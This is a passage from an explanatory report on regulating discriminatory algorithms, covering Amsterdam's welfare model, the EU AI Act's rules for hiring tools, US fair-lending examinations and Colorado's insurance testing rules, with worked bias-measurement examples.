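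Chance is harder to rule out in a pilot of this size. Suppose 600 women and 600 men had nothing wrong with their applications, and the model flagged 20% of the women and 16% of the men. The z-score would be 1.8, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some people working on Smart Check wanted about a year to keep testing and improving it. That would have given them clearer results, but it would also have exposed more people to investigations that the city could not show to be fair.

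In November 2023 the responsible city official ended the project. Critics of impact assessments can point out that all the early work failed to produce a fair model, and that the city missed the effect on parents because it had not thought to test for it. But the city found two of the disparities itself and stopped before using the model more widely. Most of the employers in New York have not shown they can do that. The city's most useful safeguard was probably testing the model on a limited number of real cases and stopping because of the result.

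The council of benefit recipients had raised a different objection, which no reweighting could have resolved. It opposed using an algorithm at all to pick out applicants for suspicion. After the city dropped the model, its staff still had to decide whom to investigate, using the kind of judgement that had produced the skewed training data.

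## The European Union's AI Act

New York's law requires employers to have their hiring tools audited but requires little of the companies that build them. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of the obligations on the vendor, which must meet them before selling the system. The procedure comes from product safety law, under which the maker of a toy or a lift checks the product against legal requirements, signs a declaration and attaches a CE mark. The Act extends this procedure to "high-risk" AI systems, which include most software that sorts job applicants.

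### The delay to December 2027

Vendors of hiring tools do not have to follow the procedure yet. In July 2026, an EU amending regulation postponed most of the Act's high-risk duties, which were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Guides written before the summer of 2026 still give the original date. The main reasons legislators gave for the delay were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule.

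Many tools will be exempt for longer. The high-risk duties apply to a system first sold before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The vendor can keep selling the same model to new customers. A résumé tool first sold to an employer in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2032 without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

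This gives vendors a reason not to fix discriminatory tools. If a vendor learns in 2028 that its tool's penalty for employment gaps harms women, redesigning the ranking may bring the tool under the Act, when it would otherwise stay outside. Ordinary discrimination law applies either way. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, from a European non-profit law centre, predicts that vendors will rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline.

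The delay has critics on both sides. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls the changes "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes only postponed this problem without fixing it. The two complaints are compatible because most of the duties on hiring tools survived. Vendors will eventually face much the same work, and applicants go without the protection until then.

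### Is the résumé tool high-risk?

Annex III lists systems intended for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk. A listed system can still avoid that label if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", as the wording reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* puts it. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal traits such as their likely performance at work.

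The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, suggests where the line falls:

| High-risk | Exempt, or outside the category |
|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for recruiters who can overrule the ranking | Scheduling interviews |
| Searching social media and résumé databases for candidates | Checking a licence number against an official register |
| Choosing which social media users see a job advert | Sorting résumés into a searchable database |
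| Background checks that flag, for example, unexplained employment gaps | Advising a candidate on how to improve a résumé |

The résumé tool is clearly in the left-hand column, as is software that looks for people to invite to apply, which New York's law doesn't cover. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a tool can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. The New York employer that avoided an audit by weighting the score at 30% could not do the same in Europe, because the classification depends mainly on what the vendor intends the tool to do.

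The vendor is the first to judge whether its own listed system is exempt. If it decides the system is exempt, it has to document why and enter the system in a public EU database. The Act originally required that entry to include a short summary of the reasons. The 2026 regulation deleted this requirement, so outsiders will see which exception the vendor relies on but not the argument for it. An authority can still ask for the full assessment. This arrangement is better than New York's null compliance, but the deleted summary would have been the easiest thing for a journalist or a trade union to check.

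An employer can also become a provider without selling anything. If it sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank résumés, it has changed the system's purpose and may take on all of a provider's duties. The 2026 regulation requires the chatbot's maker to help by sharing documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless the maker has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer to meet a provider's duties without the maker's documentation.

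### What the vendor does before the sale

Article 9 requires the vendor of a résumé tool to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The vendor must list the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the tool against measures and thresholds set in advance. The vendor sets these thresholds itself, so it can choose ones that are easy to meet.

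Article 10 requires the vendor to examine the tool's training and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. If the vendor compares the men and women in its files, it should notice that far more of the women have employment gaps, and that a model trained on those files could learn to penalise such gaps. A 2026 provision lets the vendor use sensitive data to find and reduce biases under strict conditions. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom employers will use the tool.

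A less noticed part of Article 10, which may be more useful, requires the vendor to state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The developers of the American health-care algorithm would have had to write down that they were using the cost of a patient's care to measure the patient's need, and a reader might have objected. The vendor of the résumé tool would have to explain what it means by a good employee.

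The vendor's technical documentation must cover the design choices, the test reports and the measures used to look for discriminatory effects, and the vendor must keep it for ten years. Employers receive only instructions for use, which include the tool's performance for particular groups "when appropriate", a condition that leaves the vendor some discretion.

### Who checks the vendor

The AI Act does not require anyone outside the company to check a hiring tool before it is sold. Article 43, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, assigns most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, to a procedure called internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", meaning an outside certifier that a national authority has approved.

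Under internal control, the vendor verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then checks the technical documentation against the rules for high-risk systems and confirms that the tool's design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, so the mark on a résumé tool reflects the vendor's own assessment.

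Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the only uses in Annex III that can require assessment by a notified body. Their vendors can choose internal control instead if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. A notified body may also have to examine AI in a product such as a medical device, if the safety law for that product requires it.

Self-assessment is common in product law, and it works tolerably well where defects are easy to notice. When a toy comes apart in a child's hands, people complain and the manufacturer recalls it. But women whom a hiring tool ranks too low get the same rejection letters as other applicants, so a careless assessment is much less likely to be exposed. BABL AI's review of Harver's tests had serious limits, but it was an outside check, which the Act does not require.

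### Registration and monitoring after the sale

Before selling the tool, the vendor registers it in the public EU database. The entry describes the tool's purpose and the information it uses, outlines how it works, and includes the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The vendor doesn't have to publish its bias tests. Public authorities must also register that they use a system, but private employers don't have to, so an applicant to a supermarket chain cannot use the database to learn which tool the chain has bought.

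After the sale, the vendor has to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs. The Commission originally had to set a binding template for the vendor's monitoring plan, but it now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template instead.

Vendors have difficulty monitoring their tools for discrimination because employers hold the necessary records. A vendor may know that its tool put 50 résumés at the top of a list of 1,000 without knowing the applicants' sex or whom the employer hired. Employers must watch for problems and report them to the vendor, but the Act does not require private employers to calculate selection rates by sex or ethnicity. They need to keep the system's logs for only six months unless another law requires longer, so an investigator reviewing a year of decisions may find that half the logs are gone.

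Vendors must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. This duty will probably produce few reports of discrimination, because a vendor that finds a gap between groups can usually tell itself that the employer could justify it.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

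Suppose a city council and a supermarket chain buy the same résumé tool. The council has to complete an assessment describing how, how often and for how long it will use the tool, which groups the tool is likely to affect, what specific harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what the council will do if the harm occurs, including how someone can complain. The supermarket doesn't have to complete one, because it isn't a public body, doesn't provide a public service, and is using the tool for hiring rather than lending or insurance. Yet its tool may penalise employment gaps in the same way, and it may have ten times as many applicants. A private hospital is a less obvious case. The wording refers to the kind of organisation, so a hospital that provides public health care would seem to need an assessment even for a tool that only ranks applicants for office jobs.

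The supermarket may still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. If an organisation must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act, the 2026 changes allow it to refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them in, which should save some duplication.

When the council finishes the assessment, it notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, by sending it a completed template. It doesn't have to wait for approval. As a public authority, the council must also put a summary of the findings in the EU database. A bank has to notify the regulator but doesn't have to publish a summary.

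The council could meet Article 27 without measuring anything. It has to identify harms to "categories of natural persons and groups", but it need not test the tool or compare selection rates, and it may rely on an assessment the vendor has already done. The categories may also be too broad. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines whether this model of assessment can handle intersectionality, the way traits such as race and sex combine. A council that considered women and ethnic minorities separately could miss harm specific to Black women, of the kind that appeared in the pymetrics data.

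National governments may be able to fill some of these gaps. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so a country can require stricter scrutiny before use. But vendors' duties are the same across the EU so that products can circulate freely. If this is right, a country could probably ask more of the organisations that use hiring tools but could not make vendors meet its own minimum impact ratio.

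### Turning "examine for bias" into a test

Article 10 does not specify how to measure bias or how much is allowed. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, and the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write the standards. A vendor can show compliance in other ways, but if it follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the matching requirements of the Act.

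The choice of test can decide the result. In a hypothetical case, the vendor runs the résumé tool on 400 men and 400 women, and the tool selects 100 men (25%) and 84 women (21%).

| Rule that a standard could adopt | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The impact ratio is at least 0.8 | 0.84 | Pass |
| The gap is not statistically significant | z is 1.3, below 1.96 | Pass |
| The gap is no more than three percentage points | Four points | Fail |
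| The data rule out a true ratio below 0.8 | The true ratio could plausibly be 0.68 | Fail |

A standard also has to specify which groups the vendor compares, where the test candidates come from, and whether to measure selection rates or error rates, since the two can conflict.

The standards are well behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated by its research service on 21 October 2026, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one, on quality management, is finished. CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026.

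The draft on bias, prEN 18283, is more recent. It reached the comment stage in autumn 2026, and the German standards body's listing, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dates its edition of the draft to November. According to StandICT.eu's summary, *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, the draft covers both bias in data and bias from algorithm design choices. The inclusion of design choices is welcome because the gap penalty could come from one even if the data were flawless.

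The same summary also states, more troublingly, that the draft's scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A vendor that specified equal error rates might then find no unwanted bias in a tool whose impact ratio for women is 0.68, while a vendor that specified equal selection rates would have to fix the same tool. The people whom the tool rejects have no say in the specification. The word "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias, and the final text may well tie the specification to discrimination law. If it doesn't, vendors would largely set the standard for judging their own tools.

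#### Should standards bodies decide what is fair?

*Standardised bias?* discusses the limits of what standards bodies can do here. In a request quoted in the article, the Commission expects the standards to minimise risks to fundamental rights, which is a far more political task than deciding how strong a ladder should be. Parliaments and courts normally decide how large a disparity a society will accept, and for what reason. EU discrimination law sets no numerical threshold, and engineers on a committee have no special authority to choose one.

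A complainant in a case before the European Ombudsman questioned the range of experts on the committee that drafts the AI standards. The complainant had asked the Commission in May 2025 for documents on the experts' affiliations. The schedule is also a concern. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the organisations may skip the final vote on a draft if the comment stage goes well, and deal with the comments in the next version. If they do this with the bias standard, an objection made this winter to its concept of bias might not be addressed until the second edition, after vendors have built their tests around the first.

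The argument for a standard is that without one, every vendor invents its own test, and inspectors have to argue about method before they can consider the result. New York's published audits, with their impossible ratios and random test data, show what happens when a law leaves such details open. Engineers are also the right people to say how many test candidates a vendor needs and how to report uncertainty.

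The standard should specify how vendors measure and report disparities for every protected characteristic they can test, but leave open how large a disparity is acceptable. The Commission can adopt its own specifications if the standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. A vendor that follows the standard would be presumed to comply only with the AI Act, so a court could still find that an employer who used the tool had indirectly discriminated.

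### What authorities may demand to see

A market surveillance authority can demand the vendor's documentation, which applicants can't request, and the data the vendor used to train and test the tool. It can also obtain the source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. It doesn't have to wait for a complaint. This access is much more than New York's auditors can insist on, and roughly what an auditor would need to search for a less discriminatory alternative.

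Equality bodies, such as the Dutch and French institutions that ruled against Meta, have weaker rights. Under the original Article 77, they could ask a company directly for the documents it keeps under the Act. Since July 2026 they send the request to the market surveillance authority, which has to answer without undue delay and, where necessary, get the documents from the vendor or employer. This makes equality bodies depend on another agency's speed, though that agency may be harder for a company to ignore. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether someone broke discrimination law, an equality body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. That could be a paired test on the real product with the employer's settings, which outside researchers can rarely arrange.

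The Commission's AI Office itself supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model. It also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform, which would include Facebook's delivery of job adverts. The Office can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to explain its system and appoint outside auditors. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. France's Défenseur des droits, whose findings Meta rejected, has no comparable powers. But Facebook's existing system went on the market long before December 2027, so the high-risk duties would apply to it only after a significant change in design.

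### Compared with New York's law

The two laws would catch different faults, assuming that companies complied with both:

| Fault | AI Act | New York's Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool penalises employment gaps for no good reason | The vendor's file should give the reason, and an authority can question it | The ratio may show that women do worse, but not why |
| The tool disadvantages disabled or older applicants | The vendor's examination should cover them | The audit doesn't test for it |
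| The employer uses the score as one factor among several | The tool is still high-risk | The employer may need no audit |
| Women do worse at one particular employer | Visible only if someone collects that employer's results | Visible if the audit uses that employer's own records |
| The vendor's own tests are careless | No outsider has to look before the sale | An independent auditor calculates the ratios every year |

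The Act is better suited to finding out why a tool treats people as it does, while New York's law is better at showing the public what happened to actual applicants. Anyone who finds a New York audit can check its arithmetic. Gerchick and colleagues could catalogue the faults of 116 audits because employers had to publish them, but researchers will have no such collection of European vendors' bias tests.

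Neither New York's law nor the AI Act would reliably have exposed the disparities at individual positions in the pymetrics data. A New York audit could have pooled the positions and so hidden the disparities. In Europe, pymetrics could have tested its models on its balanced group of past players before selling them, recorded that they passed, and signed the declaration.

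## Supervision by examiners: the example of US lending

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties take effect, European authorities will be able to demand a hiring vendor's internal files. US financial regulators have long had similar access to lenders. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in housing and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) forbids it in every kind of credit. To enforce these laws, regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) routinely send examiners to lenders' offices to look for evidence of discrimination. If examiners find a weakness, such as a pricing model that nobody has tested, they can direct the lender to fix it. If the lender doesn't, the regulator can begin formal enforcement.

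Borrowers can complain and sue, but a regulator can also examine a lender's files even if no borrower has noticed anything wrong. The EEOC, by contrast, relies almost exclusively on complaints, as Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Fair Lending Model*.

Unlike an employer under New York's audit law, a lender can't avoid examination by giving a score a weight of only 30%, because the lending law covers anyone who directly provides credit. Examinations are also confidential, so a lender can show its test results to an examiner without giving them to every rejected applicant's lawyer. Some New York employers seem to have feared that publishing their audits would give lawyers this kind of evidence. But confidentiality also prevents the public from checking whether the examiners are doing their job. Mortgages are a partial exception, because a 1975 statute makes lenders publish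 data on individual loans.

Companies that only sell credit scores are outside the regime, so the lender has to answer for a score it may not have built.

### What lenders do before they use a model

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people from dozens of organisations: 11 engineers, 10 third parties such as vendors, 7 lawyers and 7 current or former regulators. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending. Earlier research had found that companies not subject to fair lending laws often have no such team.

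The team usually begins by sorting models by risk. It most closely examines models used to decide who gets a loan, or at what price, and may only briefly review those that have little effect on customers.

Next, the team reviews the variables, mainly to prevent disparate treatment. Staff remove protected characteristics and ask whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection with repaying a loan. They also look for proxies by measuring how closely each variable correlates with protected characteristics. Some lenders keep a red list of variables that modellers may not use, a yellow list of those that need more analysis and a green list of those with a clear link to credit. A late payment on an earlier loan would probably be green, and a postcode might be yellow or red.

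The riskiest models then go through a test for disparate impact. Outside mortgages, many lenders estimate applicants' race with BISG. They calculate impact ratios, and for models that produce a score they often use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sigma}$$

If group A averages 700 points and group B 670, and the standard deviation is 60, then $d$ is 0.5. Regulators have never specified which measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable.

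One lawyer's institution compared the model's predicted default rate for each group with that group's past rate. If 10% of White borrowers and 15% of Black borrowers had defaulted, and the model predicted about the same, the institution considered the model low-risk. This test is weak because it uses the past gap to justify the predicted one, even though higher interest rates may have pushed some borrowers into default. It also does not check whether another model could predict repayment as well with a smaller gap.

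### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Such an alternative often exists because measures such as accuracy count a model's mistakes regardless of whom they affect. If a model is right about 83% of borrowers, it is wrong about 17%, and a second model can be wrong equally often about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Models have less room to differ as accuracy rises, and two models that never made a mistake would treat everyone identically.

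Suppose a lender tests its models on 1,000 past borrowers, 500 from each of two groups. In group A, 400 repaid their loans, and in group B, 350 did. Each model would have approved 720 of the 1,000.

| Model | Correct decisions | Approved from A | Approved from B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 830 (83.0%) | 420 (84%) | 300 (60%) | 0.71 |
| Candidate 1 | 830 (83.0%) | 400 (80%) | 320 (64%) | 0.80 |
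| Candidate 2 | 822 (82.2%) | 385 (77%) | 335 (67%) | 0.87 |
| Candidate 3 | 790 (79.0%) | 370 (74%) | 350 (70%) | 0.95 |

The lender decides how much accuracy it is willing to lose, called the tolerance $\tau$. Among the candidates $M$, it then looks for the model $m$ with the highest impact ratio $r(m)$ whose accuracy $a(m)$ is no more than $\tau$ below that of the original model $m_0$:

$$\max_{m \in M}\; r(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a(m) \ge a(m_0) - \tau$$

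With a tolerance of one percentage point, the lender picks candidate 2. With a tolerance of zero, it picks candidate 1, which still improves on the original and approves the same number of good and bad loans. Candidate 3 has the smallest disparity but would need a tolerance of four points.

A small loss of accuracy can be expensive. Candidate 2 approves four more bad loans than the original and four fewer good ones. If a good loan earns $1,000 and a bad one loses $5,000, profit falls from $300,000 to $276,000, or by 8%. But the difference in accuracy may be due to chance. The two models disagree about at least 70 borrowers, and even if they were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference of eight or more correct decisions at least 40% of the time. The lender would need to test both models on more borrowers to tell whether the original is more accurate.

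#### One variable at a time, or thousands of models

Most lenders in the study relied on "drop-one" analysis, in which staff remove a single variable, retrain the model, check the disparity and accuracy, and repeat this for the next variable. The method requires few resources and is easy to explain, but it tests only a small fraction of the possible alternatives. For a model with 20 variables, it produces 20 candidates, while there are more than a million ways to choose a subset of those variables.

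Drop-one analysis also works poorly when variables overlap. If a postcode and the branch where someone applied carry much the same information, removing either one changes little, because the retrained model relies on the other. The lender would have to remove both, but drop-one analysis removes only one variable at a time. One engineer who had also worked as a regulator called it an "old school method" that no longer works, and most participants thought complex models needed something better.

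A few lenders generate thousands of candidate models by varying the inputs and the settings of the training program. They then choose the model with the smallest disparity among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Staff use the demographic data only to compare finished models, so race is never an input to the model. Lawyers at one firm were comfortable with this separation.

When a lender searches several thousand candidate models, the best one's good result is probably partly luck, so the lender should test that model on borrowers whose data it did not use in the search. Similarly, Amsterdam's corrected welfare model looked fair until the city ran it on new applications.

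A wider search doesn't guarantee a better result for everyone either. Lenders may have to consider a two-by-seven grid of demographic groups, and a change that helps one group can widen the gap for another.

### Why lenders do the work

Participants told Black and colleagues that examinations drove their work much more than private lawsuits did. A lawyer whose institution goes through fair lending exams "all the time" said it looked for alternatives mainly to avoid an unpleasant exam. The institution documented its searches because it expected examiners to ask for them. Settlements between regulators and other lenders also gave fair lending teams an argument for raising their own standards.

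A borrower who sues must first find evidence of a disparity, while an examiner can start by asking for the lender's tests. If the lender has none, that alone is a finding. Lenders therefore have a reason to test even when no borrower is likely to sue.

The study can't show how much discrimination the examinations prevented, because it has no measurements of disparities before and after them. Banks also differ from other companies in ways that could explain their more formal procedures. The interviews included no one from smaller lenders or state regulators, and people may describe their own compliance work too favourably. But many participants criticised their employers, and people in different roles gave similar explanations, so the conclusion about motives seems reliable for large lenders.

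The examiners' interests also limited the testing. An engineer reported that firms tested mostly for race and sex because that satisfied regulators, although the law protects other characteristics too.

### What the fairness teams could not do

#### The business side makes the decision

In most of these firms, the fair lending team only gives advice. It can find candidate 2 in the example above, but an executive can decide that switching to it isn't worth the cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. One engineer said company policy allowed this, and several other participants described the same arrangement.

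US law doesn't require lenders to eliminate every disparity, and under ECOA a lender could traditionally defend a practice by showing that it meets a legitimate business need. The difficulty is that the lender's business staff also decide which alternatives are acceptable.

#### Improvised thresholds

Few firms had a fixed tolerance. Staff responsible for the model's performance argued with staff responsible for fair lending, and the outcome varied from case to case. One participant called the question "the source of half of my misery in life".

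Several firms tolerated no loss of performance. Some modellers judged performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen borrower who repays a better score than a randomly chosen one who defaults. One participant had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful, which is equivalent to ranking one pair of borrowers in a million differently. Yet lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% as economic conditions change before they retrain it. If lenders accept a loss of that size for convenience, it is hard to see why they should reject a much smaller one to reduce discrimination.

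Some participants wanted the CFPB to set a numerical threshold. That would settle many arguments, but firms might stop searching once they reached it. The lack of a prescribed method also let some firms try better methods. One firm moved from drop-one analysis to adversarial networks, in which, typically, one model is trained to predict repayment and a second to predict the borrower's group from the first one's output. An engineer at the firm thought adversarial networks were far more effective.

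#### Developers who may not see the results

Lenders worry that if developers use race to reduce a disparity, a court could consider this disparate treatment. Many therefore keep demographic data from developers. A separate team tests the model, and in some firms the developers aren't allowed to see the results. An engineer described developers who were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it, so they had to guess at a correction and send the model back for another test.

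One institution gave developers a tool that estimates a model's disparities without showing them anyone's race. It limited how often they could use the tool, because someone who ran 150 versions of a model through it could work out the demographic information from the results. Other firms now let the same team build the best-performing model and then test it for disparities.

Black and colleagues consider the legal fear exaggerated, drawing on work by the law professor Pauline Kim. Choosing the model with the smallest gap from several finished models that all ignore race is substantially different from adding points to every Black applicant's score. Still, no lender wants to be the test case, and participants reported that regulators had not clearly approved many of the newer methods.

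#### Paperwork for the examiner

When a lender wants to keep a model that shows a disparity, it often prepares a memo for the regulator. The memo lists the variables and test results, along with any alternatives the lender found and its reasons for rejecting them. This record is valuable to an examiner who reads it critically. But one participant saw a large gap between searching for alternatives to show the regulator an effort and actually trying to find one.

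A lawyer at one bank said the bank often did no statistical testing of ordinary credit models because it was confident it could defend them as common practice. Routine inspection made testing normal in this industry, but it did not ensure that every lender tested its models or tested them well.

### After the change to Regulation B

The CFPB implements ECOA through Regulation B. On 22 April 2026 the bureau published a final rule that removed the "effects test", Regulation B's term for disparate impact, and declared that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule, which took effect on 21 July, also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special programmes for disadvantaged groups.

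The bureau argues that ECOA lacks the wording on which disparate-impact claims rest in some other anti-discrimination laws, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that the proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and that the bureau adopted it unchanged.

Examinations had changed before the rule did. Black and colleagues cite an earlier memo in which the CFPB announced that it would no longer pursue supervision or enforcement of bias "based solely on statistical evidence". The memo in effect ended the agency's reviews of possible disparate impact without changing the statute or the regulation. Examiners have the freedom to press a lender to do more than the rules require, but that same freedom allows their superiors to tell them to stop looking for discrimination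 of this kind.

Several parts of the system remain:

- **The ban on disparate treatment.** Lenders still have a reason to review variables for obvious proxies.
- **The statute itself.** Borrowers can still sue under ECOA, and a regulation can't settle what the statute means. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that it covers disparate impact. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether they will accept the bureau's new reading, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.
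- **The Fair Housing Act.** It is a separate law that also covers disparate impact, but it applies to mortgages and housing, so it doesn't help someone refused a car loan or a credit card.
- **State law.** California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that they would go on enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending, as Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

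Both the federal rule and the state rules are being challenged in court. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the CFPB's changes. Rouzer (2026) describes the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a statement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. The suit is the second of its kind, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, the same fear that keeps developers away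 from demographic data.

Black and colleagues conducted their interviews before the rule changed, so the interviews don't show whether lenders have since cut back on testing. Lenders do have an incentive to cut back. If examiners no longer ask for a disparity test, a lender benefits less from running one, while a bad result could still help a borrower or a state attorney general in court. One lawyer in the study pointed out that testing without a legal duty can add to a firm's risk. But a large lender that operates in New Jersey or California may find it simpler to keep a single procedure nationwide.

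### Colorado's unfinished rules for insurers

Insurers set prices and accept customers much as lenders do, but a participant who knew the insurance industry told Black and colleagues that regular bias testing wasn't happening there, because nothing required it. Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) was meant to change this. It forbids insurers to use outside data, such as credit histories or shopping habits, or models built on them, in ways that unfairly discriminate, and it requires the state's insurance commissioner to write testing rules for each type of insurance. Insurers must also maintain a system for managing the risk of discrimination and have their chief risk officer attest to it. They get a reasonable time to correct any problem. Their filings count as trade secrets, though the commissioner may publish combined or anonymised figures.

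A draft testing rule for life insurance followed in 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would have required insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and compare approval rates across racial groups, after controlling for age, gender, tobacco use and the type and size of the policy. If a gap was statistically significant and reached five percentage points, the insurer would have had to identify the variables responsible. A similar test would have applied to premiums, with a 5% threshold.

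The draft was more precise than anything the CFPB gave lenders, which makes its faults easy to see. If an insurer approves 97% of White applicants and 93% of Black applicants, the gap is only four points, so the insurer doesn't have to test further, even though it refuses Black applicants more than twice as often as White applicants.

The second stage has a deeper problem. For premiums, the insurer would fit two regressions, one with all its variables $x_j$ and one that also includes estimated race:

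$$\text{premium} = \alpha + \sum_j \beta_j x_j \qquad\qquad \text{premium} = \alpha' + \sum_j \beta'_j x_j + \sum_g \gamma_g\,\text{race}_g$$

Under the draft, an outside variable was unfairly discriminatory if its coefficient differed between the equations with and without race. The idea is that a variable standing in for race should lose some of its weight once race is included.

But suppose an insurer charges $1 plus two cents for every point of a credit-based risk score, and White customers average 30 points and Black customers 40. The average premiums are $1.60 and $1.80. Because the score fully determines the premium, its coefficient is two cents whether or not the regression includes race, so the score passes however closely it tracks race. To find out whether the score is mainly a proxy, the insurer would have to compare it with actual deaths and claims. With messier data, coefficients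 nearly always shift a little when race is added, and the draft set no minimum difference, so harmless variables could fail.

Colorado never adopted this draft. The life insurers' trade association presented its own version in June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). The state has instead extended its governance rules, which require insurers to document how they manage outside data and models. Since 15 October 2025, those rules have covered car and health insurers as well as life insurers, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025).

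The governance rules call for an annual report that describes the insurer's quantitative testing, but the regulator has waived that part because there is no testing rule. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance still expected life insurers to include the description in reports after that year's (*Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, 2025). A new version dated 10 June 2026 dropped the deadline. The waiver now covers all three types of insurance until the state adopts testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Life insurers' reports due on 1 December 2026, more than five years after the law passed, therefore did not have to describe any quantitative testing.

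Colorado could rely on supervision in the meantime. The 2021 law lets the commissioner examine an insurer's use of outside data in any part of its business, so examiners could ask for whatever tests the insurer has run. Other regulators are moving in this direction. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners is expanding its pilot programme for evaluating insurers' AI, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. In early December, Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* that a second state wants to require ongoing testing.

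## What a bad result obliges a company to do

Suppose an auditor finds that the résumé tool has an impact ratio of 0.67 for women. A law could attach any of four consequences to that number:

| Consequence | A real rule | What follows from a ratio of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication only | New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer posts the ratio and may go on using the tool |
| A duty to justify or fix | Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, from December 2027 | The vendor must act against bias in its data that is likely to cause unlawful discrimination, but no particular ratio triggers the duty |
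| A ban on use | Apparently none that applies automatically | A European data protection authority can forbid a high-risk use of personal data, but decides case by case |
| Evidence in a lawsuit | California's employment rules, since October 2025 | A rejected applicant can cite the result, and the employer can show what it did about it |

An automatic ban would be hard to defend, because a low ratio can be due to chance or be justified. But a duty to fix disparities can include a numerical limit. In 2022 the US government persuaded Meta to accept such a limit on disparities in who saw housing adverts on its platforms.

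### The limit Meta accepted

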